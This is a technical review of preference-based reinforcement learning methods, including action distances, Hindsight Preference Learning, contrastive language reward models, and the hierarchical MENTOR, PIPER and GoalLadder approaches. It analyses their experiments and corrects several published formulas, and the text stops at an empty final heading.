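The best argument for asking people about behaviour is that much of what they care about doesn't show in the final state. The last image shows a broken vase but not a near miss. If a robot that passes close to the vase breaks it on 1% of trips, the final images from the other 99% look the same as a careful robot's. A person who judges only final images has a 37% chance of seeing no broken vase in 100 trips. Final images may also never show noise at night or a lane change that frightens the passenger.

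One way to decide is to ask whether the person would still object if the route worked perfectly. If they dislike the door on the right because they think it is locked, the agent can try the handle. Their answer can then guide exploration, as in HuGE, but should not become part of the reward. If they dislike the noise, they will object however quickly the robot arrives, so the objection belongs in the cost. The vase is a harder case because the objection depends on a belief about risk that the agent could test only by breaking vases. Accepting the person's judgment is safer there, even if the route is longer.

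## Inferring the goal from comparisons of trajectories

Most preference datasets contain ordinary comparisons of segments or trajectories and do not record whether the person was judging the goal or the route. The standard reward model is poorly suited to inferring which. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2023) point out in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* that it scores every step separately, so it never learns which states lead to which. It also trains only on labelled segments, which are a small part of the agent's experience.

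The methods below keep these comparisons but give the reward model more to learn from. One uses action distances, the number of steps the current policy needs to get from one state to another. Hindsight Preference Learning uses what happened after each action. A method for language models compares unfinished answers with good finished ones.

### Action distances

*Exploiting Action Distances for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (ICML workshop, 2023) starts from the fact that the policy trains alongside the reward model. If people's preferences are about a goal, the policy's behaviour should indicate what that goal probably is.

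Suppose someone wants a robot arm to open a drawer. After some comparisons, the reward model gives higher scores to states near the handle, and the policy learns to go there. It can soon reach the handle from almost anywhere in about 20 steps, while it reaches other places slowly or not at all. The action distance, which is essentially the same as the dynamical distance, therefore shows where the policy is heading.

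The reward model learned the goal from the person's answers, and the policy learned it from the reward model. The action distance therefore adds information about how states connect, which the agent can collect without asking anyone, but no new information about what the person wants.

Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2023), in *Exploiting Unlabeled Data for Feedback Efficient Human Preference based Reinforcement Learning*, train such a distance inside the reward model. Their loss is

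L_a = average of (‖e(sᵢ) − e(sⱼ)‖² − (j − i))²,

where sᵢ and sⱼ are an earlier and a later state from the same trajectory, and e(s) is the output of the reward model's last hidden layer. As in dynamical distance learning, only recent trajectories count.

The reward model computes its score directly from e(s), so the loss limits how quickly the score can change. If the loss is zero, the vectors of two states k steps apart are √k apart, and their scores can differ by at most a constant times √k. A comparison that raises the score of one state therefore tends to raise the scores of its neighbours, including states that nobody has compared.

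The formula gives the same distance in both directions. In the corridor with the one-way door, getting from cell 2 to cell 3 takes one step and getting back takes six. If both trips are equally common in the data, the best fit is 3.5 steps for each.

The full loss in this version is

L = L_CE + 0.5 L_t + 3 L_a,

where L_CE is the usual cross-entropy loss on the comparisons. L_t is a triplet loss, which assumes that the person would have preferred any trajectory they have not judged. It makes the predicted rewards of such a trajectory more like those of a preferred trajectory than those of a rejected one. The rest of the system is PEBBLE, a successor to the 2017 method that trains its policy with soft actor-critic and recomputes all stored rewards whenever the reward model changes.

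Verma and colleagues tested this on two simulated tasks, with a program providing the preference labels. On Quadruped-Walk, with at most 1,000 labels, PEBBLE reached a return of about 400, while the new method roughly matched the return of about 980 achieved by an agent trained on the true reward. On Sweep-Into, where a robot arm sweeps an object into a target area, the new method succeeded almost every time with up to 10,000 labels. SURF, which uses the reward model to label extra comparisons, succeeded about 75% of the time in its own paper. Each added loss improved on PEBBLE when used alone, and combining them worked best. But people would need about 11 hours to provide 10,000 labels at the pace of HuGE's annotators, who took just under four seconds per label.

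On the workshop paper's six robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, action distances outperformed auxiliary tasks that taught the reward model about the environment's dynamics or about a distance unrelated to time. Metcalf and colleagues train the reward model on a dynamics task, predicting a representation of the next state. This can still improve performance. Over five tasks with two label budgets each, one version raised the average return from 46% to 64% of that of an agent trained on the true reward. Another version, with a different prediction loss, did no better than PEBBLE on average because it failed completely on the robot-arm tasks. Predicting the next state requires no assumption that the person has a destination in mind, so it should also suit preferences about walking or running.

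### When the policy misleads the reward model

Training the reward model on the policy's behaviour can reinforce early mistakes. Suppose the reward model wrongly scores hovering beside the drawer as highly as opening it. The policy learns to hover, and soon the latest trajectories contain nothing else. None of them leads to an open drawer, so the network must extrapolate that state's distance and score. The person could correct the mistake by comparing hovering with an open drawer, but the system draws its comparisons from the agent's own trajectories and so never presents that one.

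The triplet loss increases the risk because an agent that only hovers produces many unjudged trajectories of hovering, and the loss treats them all as preferred. Metcalf and colleagues raise a similar concern about Meta-Reward-Net, which uses the policy's performance to update the reward model. They write that it needs further study to make sure the policy does not bias the reward. Verma and colleagues did not test whether their agent recovers from a wrong early reward or how wrong labels affect it.

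A distance that does not depend on the policy would weaken this loop. Steccanella, Evans and colleagues (2025) learn the minimum number of actions between two states, using only recorded sequences of states. Hovering would not change that minimum, although the agent would still have to visit an open drawer to learn how far away it is. However, the minimum distance would also lose any indication of where the policy is heading, which was the reason for using action distances.

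The choice of benchmark also limits what these results show about inferring goals. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) notes that Meta-World normally trains and tests each task with a single fixed goal. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) notes that Meta-World also hides the goal from the agent's observations by default. With one fixed goal, a reward model can succeed by memorising a location, so its success doesn't show whether it has learned the purpose of that location.

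The program that replaces the person usually compares trajectories by adding up Meta-World's hand-written reward, which rises as the robot makes progress. Its answers therefore contain detailed information about distance to the goal that a person might not provide. The hand-written reward can also be wrong. In *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025), the method with the highest return on the Door-Open task had a relatively low success rate, which suggests that agents can collect reward without opening the door.

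### Hindsight Preference Learning

The comparisons also don't show which step of a segment deserves the credit. *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Fang and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by letting the reward for an action depend on what happened next. Like most of the quasimetric methods, the method trains only on recorded data, without acting in the environment.

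Suppose an agent can gamble or play safe. Gambling leads to a good state 10% of the time and a bad state 90% of the time, while playing safe always leads to a neutral state. In the example dataset, people compare a winning gamble with the safe choice twice, a winning gamble with a losing one once, and a losing gamble with the safe choice once. They always prefer the better outcome. Gambling appears five times in these comparisons and is preferred three times, so it looks much better than it is.

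Hindsight Preference Learning scores gambling separately for each outcome, say 1 if the good state follows and −1 if the bad one does, with 0 for playing safe. Gambling's average score over the outcomes in the comparisons is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, which is better than playing safe. Its average when the outcomes occur at their usual frequencies is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. The method uses the second average, which it can estimate from unlabelled recordings of behaviour.

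In general, the score of a segment is

Σ r(sₜ, aₜ | zₜ),

where zₜ is a compressed summary of the next few steps, five by default. The segments' scores go into the Bradley-Terry formula as usual. Training has four stages:

1. A variational autoencoder, a type of generative model, learns from the unlabelled data to compress the steps that follow each action into a summary z and to reconstruct them from it. Another part of the model learns which summaries are likely given only the current state and action. The loss is the reconstruction error plus 0.1 times a measure of how far these predictions are from the summaries of actual futures.
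2. The reward model trains on the labelled comparisons by minimising the cross-entropy loss, with the summary of what actually happened as an additional input.
3. For every step in the unlabelled data, the algorithm samples 20 plausible summaries and averages their rewards:

   r(s, a) = (1/20) Σ r(s, a | z⁽ˡ⁾), where l runs from 1 to 20.

4. A standard algorithm for learning from recorded data trains a policy on these averaged rewards.

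Gao and colleagues ran the gambling example 500 times. The new method consistently scored playing safe above gambling. The ordinary reward model scored gambling higher in almost half the runs, even though it predicted every label correctly.

The ordinary model can do this because the labels constrain only the total reward for each trajectory. Suppose it learns totals of 1 for a win, 0 for playing safe and −1 for a loss. It can give 0 to the gamble and then 1 for a win or −1 for a loss, or it can give 1 to the gamble and then 0 for a win or −2 for a loss. Either way, the expected total for gambling is −0.8, so a reinforcement learning algorithm that weights the outcomes by their true probabilities will still play safe. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the ordinary reward may still lead to the best policy. In this example, their reward is easier to learn from because the right choice already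 has the higher reward at the first step.

### How much hindsight helps

The main tests with human labels used D4RL, a collection of recorded behaviour from simulated robots. Annotators made 500 comparisons for each walking task where the data came from a partly trained agent, and 100 for each where half the data came from an expert. Scores are normalised so that random behaviour scores 0 and an expert scores 100. The Pen task requires a robot hand to rotate a pen.

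| Task and data | Ordinary reward model | Hindsight Preference Learning | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, partly trained agent | 64.3 | 83.0 | 97.4 |
| Hopper, half expert | 86.3 | 104.0 | 107.4 |
| Walker, partly trained agent | 69.5 | 64.1 | 82.2 |
| Walker, half expert | 90.8 | 108.9 | 111.7 |
| Pen, human demonstrations | 14.1 | 70.9 | 78.5 |
| Pen, half imitated demonstrations | 13.8 | 33.1 | 83.4 |

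The method did better in five of the six rows. The largest improvement was on human demonstrations of the pen task, although results there varied widely between runs. In the last row, imitating the preferred segments scored 31.1, so hindsight added little. Every method, including training on the true reward, failed on a further task, hammering a nail.

Implementation details also matter a great deal. In the first row, the ordinary reward model scored 64.3 in Gao and colleagues' version but only 11.6 in an earlier publication, a much larger difference than the one between the two methods. For example, the walking tasks end when the robot falls, so negative rewards can teach it to fall early. Gao and colleagues prevented this by forcing all learned rewards in those tasks to be zero or higher.

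In other experiments, the reward model was trained on comparisons from one source and used on recordings from another. For example, the comparisons might come from data that was half expert, and the recordings from a mediocre agent. Hindsight Preference Learning did best on most of these combinations, as the gambling example would suggest. Looking further ahead generally helped up to a point, after which results became erratic, probably because longer futures are harder to summarise.

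The futures come from recorded behaviour, which causes a problem when the recorded agent was clumsy. Suppose grasping a drawer handle scores 1 if the drawer then opens and −1 if the hand slips. If the recorded robot slipped 90% of the time, the average reward for grasping is −0.8. That is fair if the robot slipped because the handle is greasy. But if it slipped because it pulled at the wrong angle, a better policy could open the drawer nearly every time, and grasping should score close to 1 even though the recorded average is the same. The policy can still learn from later rewards that grasping is worthwhile, but it starts with a penalty for the right action.

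In training, the future also stops at the end of the segment, so the model does not account for what the person expects to happen next. The bootstrapped return would include this. The annotators' instructions also mixed goals with behaviour. For Hopper, they were told to rate a segment with an unstable landing as worse, even if the robot got further. Hindsight Preference Learning does not try to separate the two, so its reward reflects both.

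*Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (Verma and Metcalf, 2024) has a similar aim, but it uses a learned model of the environment that takes the whole segment as input, and it weights the rewards of the segment's steps differently.

### Goal states in language reward models

Reward models for language models usually learn from comparisons of complete answers. *Learning Goal-Conditioned Representations for Language Reward Models* (Nath, Slack and colleagues, 2024) treats each answer as a trajectory. The state is the text so far, and each action adds a token (a word or part of one). The goal is a good finished answer.

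Their reward model is a language model with an extra output for the score. At every token it produces a hidden state, a vector that represents the text up to that point. The training loss is

L = L_R + 0.5 L_C,

where L_R is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss and L_C is a contrastive loss on the hidden states:

L_C = −log σ(f(hᵢ, hⱼ)) − log(1 − σ(f(hₘ, hₙ))).

Here σ is the logistic function and f is the cosine similarity of two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The states hᵢ and hⱼ are an earlier and a later point in the preferred answer, and the loss pulls them together. The state hₘ is also from the preferred answer, while hₙ is from the dispreferred one, and the loss pushes these two apart. (The published formula lacks the minus signs, without which training would do the reverse.)

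After training, Nath and colleagues average the final hidden states of all the preferred answers in the training data and call the result the goal state. They use the similarity between this vector and the hidden state at any token as a score for partial progress, which requires no labels for individual steps.

The contrastive learning that produced temporal distances in robotics used random states as negative examples. When Nath and colleagues drew negative examples from randomly chosen answers, most of the benefit disappeared, and the model did worse than an ordinary reward model on several benchmarks. The improvement therefore seems to come mainly from contrasting good and bad answers to the same question. The score measures how much the text resembles a successful answer rather than how many tokens remain.

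### Mathematics and steering results

The mathematics experiments used a reward model with 7 billion parameters and about 258,000 pairs of solutions to 12,518 problems. The preferred solution in each pair was one with the correct final answer, and no people judged the pairs.

Nath and colleagues measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct solution scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Random guessing gives 0.5. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the contrastive loss raised AUROC from 0.618 to 0.708, the largest gain. On GSM8k, a set of school-level word problems, it raised AUROC from 0.805 to 0.852. On five other benchmarks, whose problems did not appear in training, the average gain was 0.04.

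The partial-progress score can also be used to stop bad solutions early. For each problem, the researchers sampled 50 solutions from a language model, discarded any whose score fell below zero at any token, and took a vote among the rest. On MATH, accuracy rose from 55.6% to 59.6%, and stopping each rejected solution at its first negative score would have saved about 56% of the tokens. Voting among only the five solutions with the highest final reward gave 59.7%, so the main benefit of the partial score is that it is available before a solution is complete.

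Gains were smaller when the reward model was used to train a policy. On MATH, the policy solved 45.1% of problems. A policy trained with an ordinary reward model solved 43.4%, and the policy before either kind of training solved 43.6%. On human comparisons of helpful and harmless replies, the contrastive loss raised the reward model's accuracy from 68.2% to 70.5%.

For steering, the researchers built a goal state from 20 answers that people had rated highly for helpfulness, correctness, coherence and complexity. While a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters wrote its answers, the system favoured continuations whose hidden states were similar to this goal. The comparison model was fine-tuned on the same 20 answers, and GPT-4 judged which of the two gave the better reply:

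| Quality | Steered by goal state | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 54.8% | 45.2% |
| Correctness | 56.1% | 43.9% |
| Coherence | 58.3% | 41.8% |
| Complexity | 60.8% | 39.2% |

The paper's summary describes these results as improvements of 9.6% in helpfulness and 21.6% in complexity, but those figures are the gaps between the two columns. A helpfulness win rate of 54.8% is only 4.8 points better than an even split. All four rows come from one goal state, so the experiment does not show that a user could ask for more complexity without changing the rest. In one published example, the fine-tuned model answers "This text is a prose poem" and the steered model adds a definition of prose poetry, so GPT-4's ratings may partly reflect length.

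Because the reward recognises promising text, an incomplete answer could earn a high reward for looking as if it would succeed. For unfinished solutions, the reward and the partial-progress score had a correlation of over 0.98. Replacing the final linear layer with a small network lowered the correlation to about 0.9, but also slightly lowered AUROC on most benchmarks. In a longer training run, the policy's accuracy did not decline, and Nath and colleagues saw no sign that it exploited the reward. They suggest that a low learning rate may explain this.

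These 2024 findings come from models that solved fewer than half the problems in MATH. Current models solve such problems easily, so the size of the gains may not carry over. Other researchers have used similar contrasts. In *Improving Discriminative Capability of Reward Models in RLHF Using Contrastive Learning*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues add contrastive learning to a language reward model to help it handle noisy and ambiguous comparisons. In robotics, *On-Robot Reinforcement Learning with Goal-Contrastive Rewards* learns a reward from videos. One loss makes the reward rise along successful attempts, and another separates successful attempts from failed ones. Agents trained on this reward solved about twice as many tasks as the baseline.

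### Is the goal ever explicit?

A goal-conditioned policy needs a reward that takes the goal as an input, so that a new goal doesn't require new comparisons. Each method has a part that could provide such a reward, but only the language method uses it.

| Method | Source of the distance or progress score | Where the goal appears |
|---|---|---|
| Action distances | Steps the current policy takes | Only implicitly, in where the policy goes |
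| Hindsight Preference Learning | No distance; uses the outcomes of the next few steps | Nowhere in the final reward |
| Contrastive language reward model | Similarity between hidden states | As a vector, averaged from good answers |

The action-distance loss trains a distance between any two states, so a designer could choose a goal g and use −‖e(s) − e(g)‖² as the reward. The method instead uses the distance to improve the reward for one task. In Hindsight Preference Learning, the reward model takes a short stretch of the future trajectory as an input, which is close to taking a goal. A designer could set that input to a desired outcome, but the method averages the reward over all plausible futures, so the final reward no longer depends on that input.

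The language method computes a very general goal. It averages over thousands of correct solutions to get a single vector, used for every problem, that represents what those solutions have in common. The reward model gets the specific goal from the prompt. A robot's reward model usually has no such prompt, so it has to learn both the general and the specific goal from the comparisons.

One way to provide it is to ask people why they prefer a trajectory. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) adds a reason to every comparison, with 2,000 pairs for each of three Meta-World tasks. It then tests the reward model on picking up and placing an object without a wall in the way, a fourth task for which the model had no comparisons. Such a test can distinguish a reward model that has learned what the person wants from one that has memorised where a particular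 robot should go.

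## Comparing subgoals with MENTOR, PIPER and GoalLadder

A reward learned from whole trajectories has to account for a long task all at once. The alternative is to split the task into subgoals and compare them. MENTOR and PIPER use two policies, one that proposes subgoals and one that pursues them. GoalLadder has a single policy, and a vision-language model picks its next target from images of states the agent has already reached.

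### Two policies and their difficulties

In a two-level agent, the upper policy takes the current state and the final goal and proposes a subgoal. The lower policy takes the state and the subgoal and chooses the actions. Once the lower policy reaches the subgoal or runs out of time, the upper policy proposes another. In PIPER's maze task, an episode lasts 225 steps and the upper policy proposes a subgoal every 15 steps. It therefore makes only 15 decisions per episode, so it is easier to work out how each one affected the outcome.

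The upper and lower policies learn at the same time. If the upper policy proposes a doorway early in training, when the lower policy can barely move in a straight line, the agent gets nowhere and the stored experience records the doorway as a bad choice. A thousand episodes later, the lower policy may reach the doorway easily, but an off-policy algorithm still learns from the old record. Proposing the doorway now leads to a different state and reward, a change that researchers call non-stationarity.

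The upper policy may also propose subgoals that the lower policy can't reach. In the extreme case, it proposes the final goal straight away, so the lower policy has to solve the original problem without intermediate subgoals.

Human comparisons of subgoals should reduce the non-stationarity, because a person's opinion of the doorway as a subgoal need not depend on how well the agent moves. But they may make unreachable subgoals more common, since people tend to favour the subgoal closest to the final goal.

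### MENTOR

*MENTOR* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) trains the upper policy's reward on comparisons of subgoals. Each comparison is between two pairs of a state s and a subgoal u proposed in that state, both with the same final goal g. *MENTOR* then uses a Bradley-Terry model to fit a reward r(s, u, g) to the human preferences.

The upper policy receives r(s, u, g) for proposing u, whether or not the lower policy reaches it. The reward therefore doesn't shift as the lower policy learns, but it also doesn't encourage the upper policy to choose subgoals the lower policy can reach. If the judges favour subgoals near the final goal, the upper policy gets the most reward by proposing the final goal itself.

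MENTOR therefore limits how far away a subgoal may be:

d(u, c) ≤ k,

where c is the agent's current position, described in the same terms as the goals, and d is a learned distance between 0 and 1. The distance network trains in almost the same way as in dynamical distance learning. It divides the number of steps by the episode length L, and the loss has an additional term for failures:

loss = ½ E[ (d(sᵢ, sⱼ) − (j − i)/L)² + F (d(sᵢ, u) − 1)² ],

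where F is 1 if the agent failed to reach the subgoal u and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the lower policy reaches a doorway in 10 steps of a 100-step episode, but only half the time. Dynamical distance learning would average over the successes alone, giving a distance of 10/100 = 0.1. MENTOR also counts each failure as a distance of 1, so if successes and failures supply equally many training samples, its best fit is (0.1 + 1)/2 = 0.55. This is cruder than estimating a probability of success, because the result depends on how often each kind of sample comes up, but it stops the network from treating a rarely reached subgoal as close.

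The distance is trained on recent episodes, so it also reflects the current lower policy. This was a drawback when the distance served as the agent's reward, but it is useful here because the limit is supposed to match what the lower policy can currently do. As that policy improves, the distances shrink and more subgoals come within range, even if k stays the same.

### Adjusting the limit

The limit k starts at 0.05, or about five steps in an episode of 100. The algorithm regularly tests the lower policy on subgoals that the upper policy proposes. It raises k by 0.05 if the lower policy reaches at least 60% of them and lowers k by 0.05 if the lower policy reaches fewer than 30%. Subgoals therefore start out easy and get harder only as the lower policy gets better at reaching them.

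A strict limit is difficult to optimise, so MENTOR uses a penalty. The upper policy maximises the sum of

r(s, u, g) − α max(d(u, c) − k, 0).

The right value for α is not obvious. Suppose k is 0.1, a distant subgoal has a reward of 0.9 and a distance of 0.6, and a nearby one has a reward of 0.4 and a distance of 0.05. With α = 0.5, the distant subgoal scores 0.9 − 0.25 = 0.65 and is chosen despite being far beyond the limit. With α = 5, it scores −1.6, so the nearby one is chosen. MENTOR adjusts α automatically, raising it when the proposed subgoals are beyond the limit and lowering it when they are within it. On a pick-and-place task, this worked better than fixed values of 0.5 and 5, which were slow, and 20, which was unstable.

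Raising k can also come too late, when the upper policy may have already settled on subgoals that suited the old limit. It would then never try the better subgoals that the new limit allows, and the judges would never see them. To prevent this, Zhou and colleagues add a bonus for varied proposals. They also train the reward model only on subgoals from recent episodes, because comparing subgoals that the agent has already mastered is of little further use.

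The lower policy never receives the learned reward. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching its subgoal and 0 otherwise, and it uses hindsight relabelling. It learns from experience collected by a separate exploring policy, which gets a bonus for unfamiliar states. In the final tests, the lower policy completes the task without the upper one. The upper policy therefore determines what the agent practises, as the breadcrumbs do in HuGE. Wrong comparisons can waste practice without changing what counts as success.

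### How well MENTOR worked

Zhou and colleagues tested MENTOR on five simulated robot-arm tasks and a four-room maze, with five runs each. It learned faster and more consistently than both hindsight relabelling alone and an earlier two-level method that also used human preferences. Dynamical distance learning and PEBBLE, the preference method with a single policy, rarely learned anything. On the pushing task, MENTOR needed less than a third as many episodes as hindsight relabelling, but each episode took 73% longer to compute, so its total running time was closer to half.

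A small number of comparisons made a large difference. The table shows the average number of episodes before the agent succeeded every time, and roughly how many labels that implies.

| Labels per query session | Episodes between sessions | Episodes needed | Total labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3,522 | 0 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,820 | 180 |
| 10 | 25 | 1,565 | 630 |
| 50 | 25 | 1,406 | 2,800 |

The first 180 labels roughly halved the training time, while using about 15 times as many saved only a further 23%. This makes sense if the comparisons mainly show the agent which way to go, because a rough direction takes few labels to learn.

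In most of these experiments, a program answered the comparisons. For the robot-arm tasks, it chose the subgoal with the shorter straight-line distance to the goal. Straight-line distance had failed as a direct reward for Andrychowicz and colleagues, yet it helps here, where it only ranks subgoals. The formula for the maze contained much more information. It ranked the four rooms in the order the agent has to pass through them, and within each room it favoured points near the border with the next, so it already encoded the solution to the maze.

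People also labelled subgoals for the maze and the pushing task. They disagreed with the program on 10% to 20% of pairs, and the reward models matched the labels they trained on only 75% to 80% of the time. Learning was about as fast as with the program's labels and clearly faster than without labels. But Zhou and colleagues ran each task only once with human labels, compared with five times with the program's, so this is weak evidence that human labels work as well as the program's.

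### PIPER

*PIPER* (Singh, Suttle and colleagues, 2024) also learns the upper policy's reward from comparisons, but it compares sequences of upper-level decisions rather than single decisions. The reward model scores each state-subgoal pair in a sequence, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses the sum of those scores.

Whenever PIPER reuses a stored decision, it replaces the recorded reward with this model's current score, so the doorway that received a low reward a thousand episodes ago is scored again.

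Singh and colleagues overstate the effect when they write that this eliminates the non-stationarity, because the reward model doesn't depend on the lower policy. Relabelling changes the reward but not the recorded next state, which still shows where an outdated lower policy ended up. The reward model also learns from comparisons of what the lower policy achieved, so its scores depend indirectly on that policy. To guard against changes in the reward model, PIPER takes the rewards from a copy that updates slowly. Training was less stable without this copy.

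### Labels from the goal test

In PIPER, a program rather than a person compares pairs of sequences. After each upper-level decision and the steps that follow, the program checks whether the agent is within a fixed tolerance of the goal, and gives the sequence 0 if so and −1 if not. It prefers the sequence with the higher total. For example, a sequence that reaches the goal at the end of its sixth decision and stays there totals −5, so the program prefers it to one that does so at the end of its tenth, which totals −9.

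Early in training neither sequence reaches the goal, so every comparison is a tie. PIPER therefore applies hindsight relabelling to the comparisons. It chooses a state that one of the two sequences visited and compares how well each sequence did at reaching that state. This sped up learning considerably on the picking and pushing tasks but made little difference in the maze and a kitchen task.

To keep subgoals within reach, PIPER adds a second term to the totals. It uses V(s, u), the return that the lower policy expects when it pursues subgoal u from state s. The lower policy receives −1 for every step until it reaches its subgoal, so V is roughly the negative of the number of steps it needs. The program compares the sums of

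R(s, u, g) + αV(s, u),

where R is the 0 or −1 from the goal test.

The weight α is 0.0001 for picking, pushing and a task with a hollow block, and even smaller for the maze and the kitchen. A pick-and-place episode contains about seven upper-level decisions, so even if V were −100 for each, the second term would total only −0.07, whereas being at the goal for one more decision adds 1. Under this formula, the value term can therefore only break ties. It can still matter, because ties are common when the reward is sparse, and because a label records only which total was higher, not by how much.

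In the experiments, the value term clearly improved success on picking and pushing but helped only slightly on the other three tasks. Larger weights on this term led to degenerate solutions, perhaps because the upper policy then proposes subgoals because they are easy, even when they don't help the agent reach the final goal.

Overall, PIPER succeeded more than half the time in difficult tasks where most other methods made no significant progress. A method with hand-designed movements beat it in the maze but failed on the harder tasks. In every task except the maze, all the methods that Singh and colleagues compared used one human demonstration.

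### What PIPER implies for human feedback

PIPER's results show that a reward model trained on comparisons can be useful even when the true reward is known. The model turns a sparse goal test into a score for each subgoal, which the algorithm can also apply to old experience. Comparisons used this way contain no information about what anyone wants beyond the goal that the program checks.

The results do not show that people could supply the labels. Someone would have to watch two long sequences and judge which subgoals were better, and nobody tested how accurately people can do this or how many answers they would need to give. The labelling program never makes a mistake about which sequence reached the goal, and it can label as many pairs as the algorithm needs. Relabelling goals widens this gap between the program and people, since the program can compare the same two sequences again with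 each state they visited as the goal.

PEBBLE performed badly on every task in one experiment, which used what the paper calls actual human preferences. Elsewhere the paper describes this baseline as having dense rewards, so it is unclear who or what provided the preferences. PEBBLE also has no upper policy, which alone may explain the failure.

Singh and colleagues acknowledge that people may care about things the goal test leaves out, such as not hitting walls. They suggest adding a safety reward, but someone would have to write it, which is the work human comparisons are meant to avoid.

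*Direct Preference Optimization for Primitive-Enabled Hierarchical RL* (Singh, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) introduces DIPPER, which trains the upper policy directly on preferences without a separate reward model and keeps a term for what the lower policy can reach. DIPPER improved on earlier methods by up to 40%. The preference labels again came from the sparse goal reward.

### GoalLadder

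MENTOR and PIPER both receive the final goal as a position, along with a test for whether it has been reached. *GoalLadder* (Zakharov and Whiteson, 2025) starts from an instruction such as "open the drawer" and uses a vision-language model to identify from camera images which states are closer to fulfilling it.

Like dynamical distance learning, GoalLadder uses the best state so far as the next goal. But a person choosing among five images of a valve rarely makes a mistake, while vision-language models often do, so GoalLadder keeps up to ten candidate images and compares them repeatedly.

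1. The agent runs its policy for an episode.
2. At regular intervals, the model compares five random images from the latest episode with the top-rated candidate. Any image that it judges to be better joins the list, with the average rating of the current candidates.
3. The model also compares five pairs of candidates, and the algorithm updates their ratings.
4. Every 5,000 steps, the top-rated image becomes the agent's target, and the lowest-rated candidates leave the list. The algorithm then recalculates the rewards for all stored experience.

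The ratings follow the Elo system from chess. If candidates i and j have ratings eᵢ and eⱼ, the expected score of i is

Eᵢ = 1 / (1 + 10^((eⱼ − eᵢ)/400)),

and after the comparison its rating changes to

eᵢ + 32(Sᵢ − Eᵢ),

where Sᵢ is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and 0.5 for a draw, as in chess. (The paper prints −1 for a win and 1 for a loss, which would lower the winner's rating.)

When two candidates have equal ratings, each has an expected score of 0.5, so the winner gains 32 × (1 − 0.5) = 16 points and the loser drops by 16. The gap is now 32 points, and the expected score of the higher-rated candidate is about 0.55. If the model gives the opposite answer the next time it compares this pair, that candidate loses about 17.5 points and the other gains the same amount. One wrong answer thus roughly cancels one right answer, and the next comparison can determine which candidate is rated higher.

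### Which errors the ratings absorb

The Elo formula is the Bradley-Terry model on a different scale, where a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one. If the model comparing two images picks the better one 75% of the time, their ratings tend to move apart until the gap is about 191 points, where the expected score is also 0.75. A less accurate model produces a smaller gap, but the better image still tends to get the higher rating as long as the model is right more than half the time.

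A Bradley-Terry reward model also averages over errors, but across thousands of different images, most of which appear in only a few comparisons. GoalLadder concentrates its comparisons on a list of ten candidate images. In the robot-arm tasks, it makes comparisons every 500 steps, so a full list goes through ten rounds of five comparisons before the target changes. Each candidate takes part in about ten of these comparisons, so one lucky win rarely makes it the target.

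Repeating comparisons doesn't help if the model makes the same mistake each time. Müller and Kudenko found one such mistake when they showed small vision-language models every pair of images in both orders. A model unaffected by order would choose the second image half the time, but in all four robot-arm environments, at least 80% of the models' choices favoured it.

In GoalLadder's rating step, this bias towards the second image would mostly cancel out if each candidate appears equally often in both positions. It could do more harm when new images are added to the list. The published formula puts the current best candidate first and the new image second, so a biased judge would admit many images that are no improvement, and these would take up places in the list until the ratings removed them. GoalLadder used Gemini 2.0 Flash, which Müller and Kudenko did not test, and Zakharov and Whiteson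 do not report how often it favoured the second image.

A systematic error in how the model assesses the task would be worse. If it rates an image of a gripper touching the drawer handle as closer to an open drawer than an image of the drawer pulled out by two centimetres, each repeated comparison reinforces the wrong image's place at the top of the ranking.

### Results with GoalLadder

Zakharov and Whiteson tested GoalLadder on two classic control problems and five Meta-World robot-arm tasks, with three runs each. It succeeded about 95% of the time on average. The best competitor, RL-VLM-F, which trains a reward model on a vision-language model's answers, succeeded about 45% of the time with the same vision-language model and the same rate of questions. GoalLadder almost matched an agent trained on the true reward and did better at opening a drawer, where that agent sometimes learned to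 reach the handle but not to pull it.

GoalLadder learned the robot-arm tasks after about 4,500 questions. PEBBLE needed about 15,000 labels to do equally well, even though its labels came from the true reward and contained no errors.

The comparison with RL-VLM-F does not show how much of the improvement came from the ratings. RL-VLM-F needs enough answers to learn a score for every possible image, while GoalLadder bases its reward on a distance learned without any answers. A version of GoalLadder that kept this distance but used the model's latest choice instead of the ratings would have separated the effect of the ratings from that of the distance.

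### When images look alike

The distance comes from an autoencoder, a network trained on everything the agent sees to compress each camera image into 16 numbers and reconstruct the image from them. If z is the compressed current image and z* is the compressed target image, the basic reward is −‖z − z*‖, the negative straight-line distance between them.

In practice, the algorithm rescales this reward to between 0 and 1 and raises it to the 20th power. A rescaled reward of 0.9 becomes 0.12, and 0.5 becomes about one millionth, so the agent receives almost nothing until its view closely resembles the target. A distant target would therefore provide little guidance, which is why the ladder of intermediate images is important.

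The autoencoder can place two images close together even when the states they show are many steps apart. Suppose the target image shows a robot hand holding an open drawer. When the hand hovers in front of the closed drawer, most of the image is the same, and the small strip that differs contributes little to the reconstruction error. But the agent still has to grasp the handle and pull. The autoencoder can also place two images far apart when both show the task completed. If the robot opens the drawer and then moves its arm away, the reward falls because the arm is in a different place.

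A still image also doesn't show speed. MountainCar, one of the control problems, requires a weak car to rock back and forth in a valley until it has enough momentum to climb out. A stationary car at the bottom looks the same as one speeding through on its way up, although the moving car needs far fewer steps to reach the top. To gain momentum, the car also has to drive away from its target for a while. GoalLadder still solved the problem, which is possible because the agent maximises its total future reward and can accept a temporary loss.

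Zakharov and Whiteson acknowledge that visual similarity may be a poor substitute for progress, and that the method needs tasks whose success is visible in a single image. They suggest using better visual features. Another option would be to learn to estimate the number of steps between states, since the agent already collects the trajectories needed for training. This estimate would place the closed drawer far from the open one, but it would still depend on the arm's position, which is irrelevant to the task.

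### More recent vision-language judges

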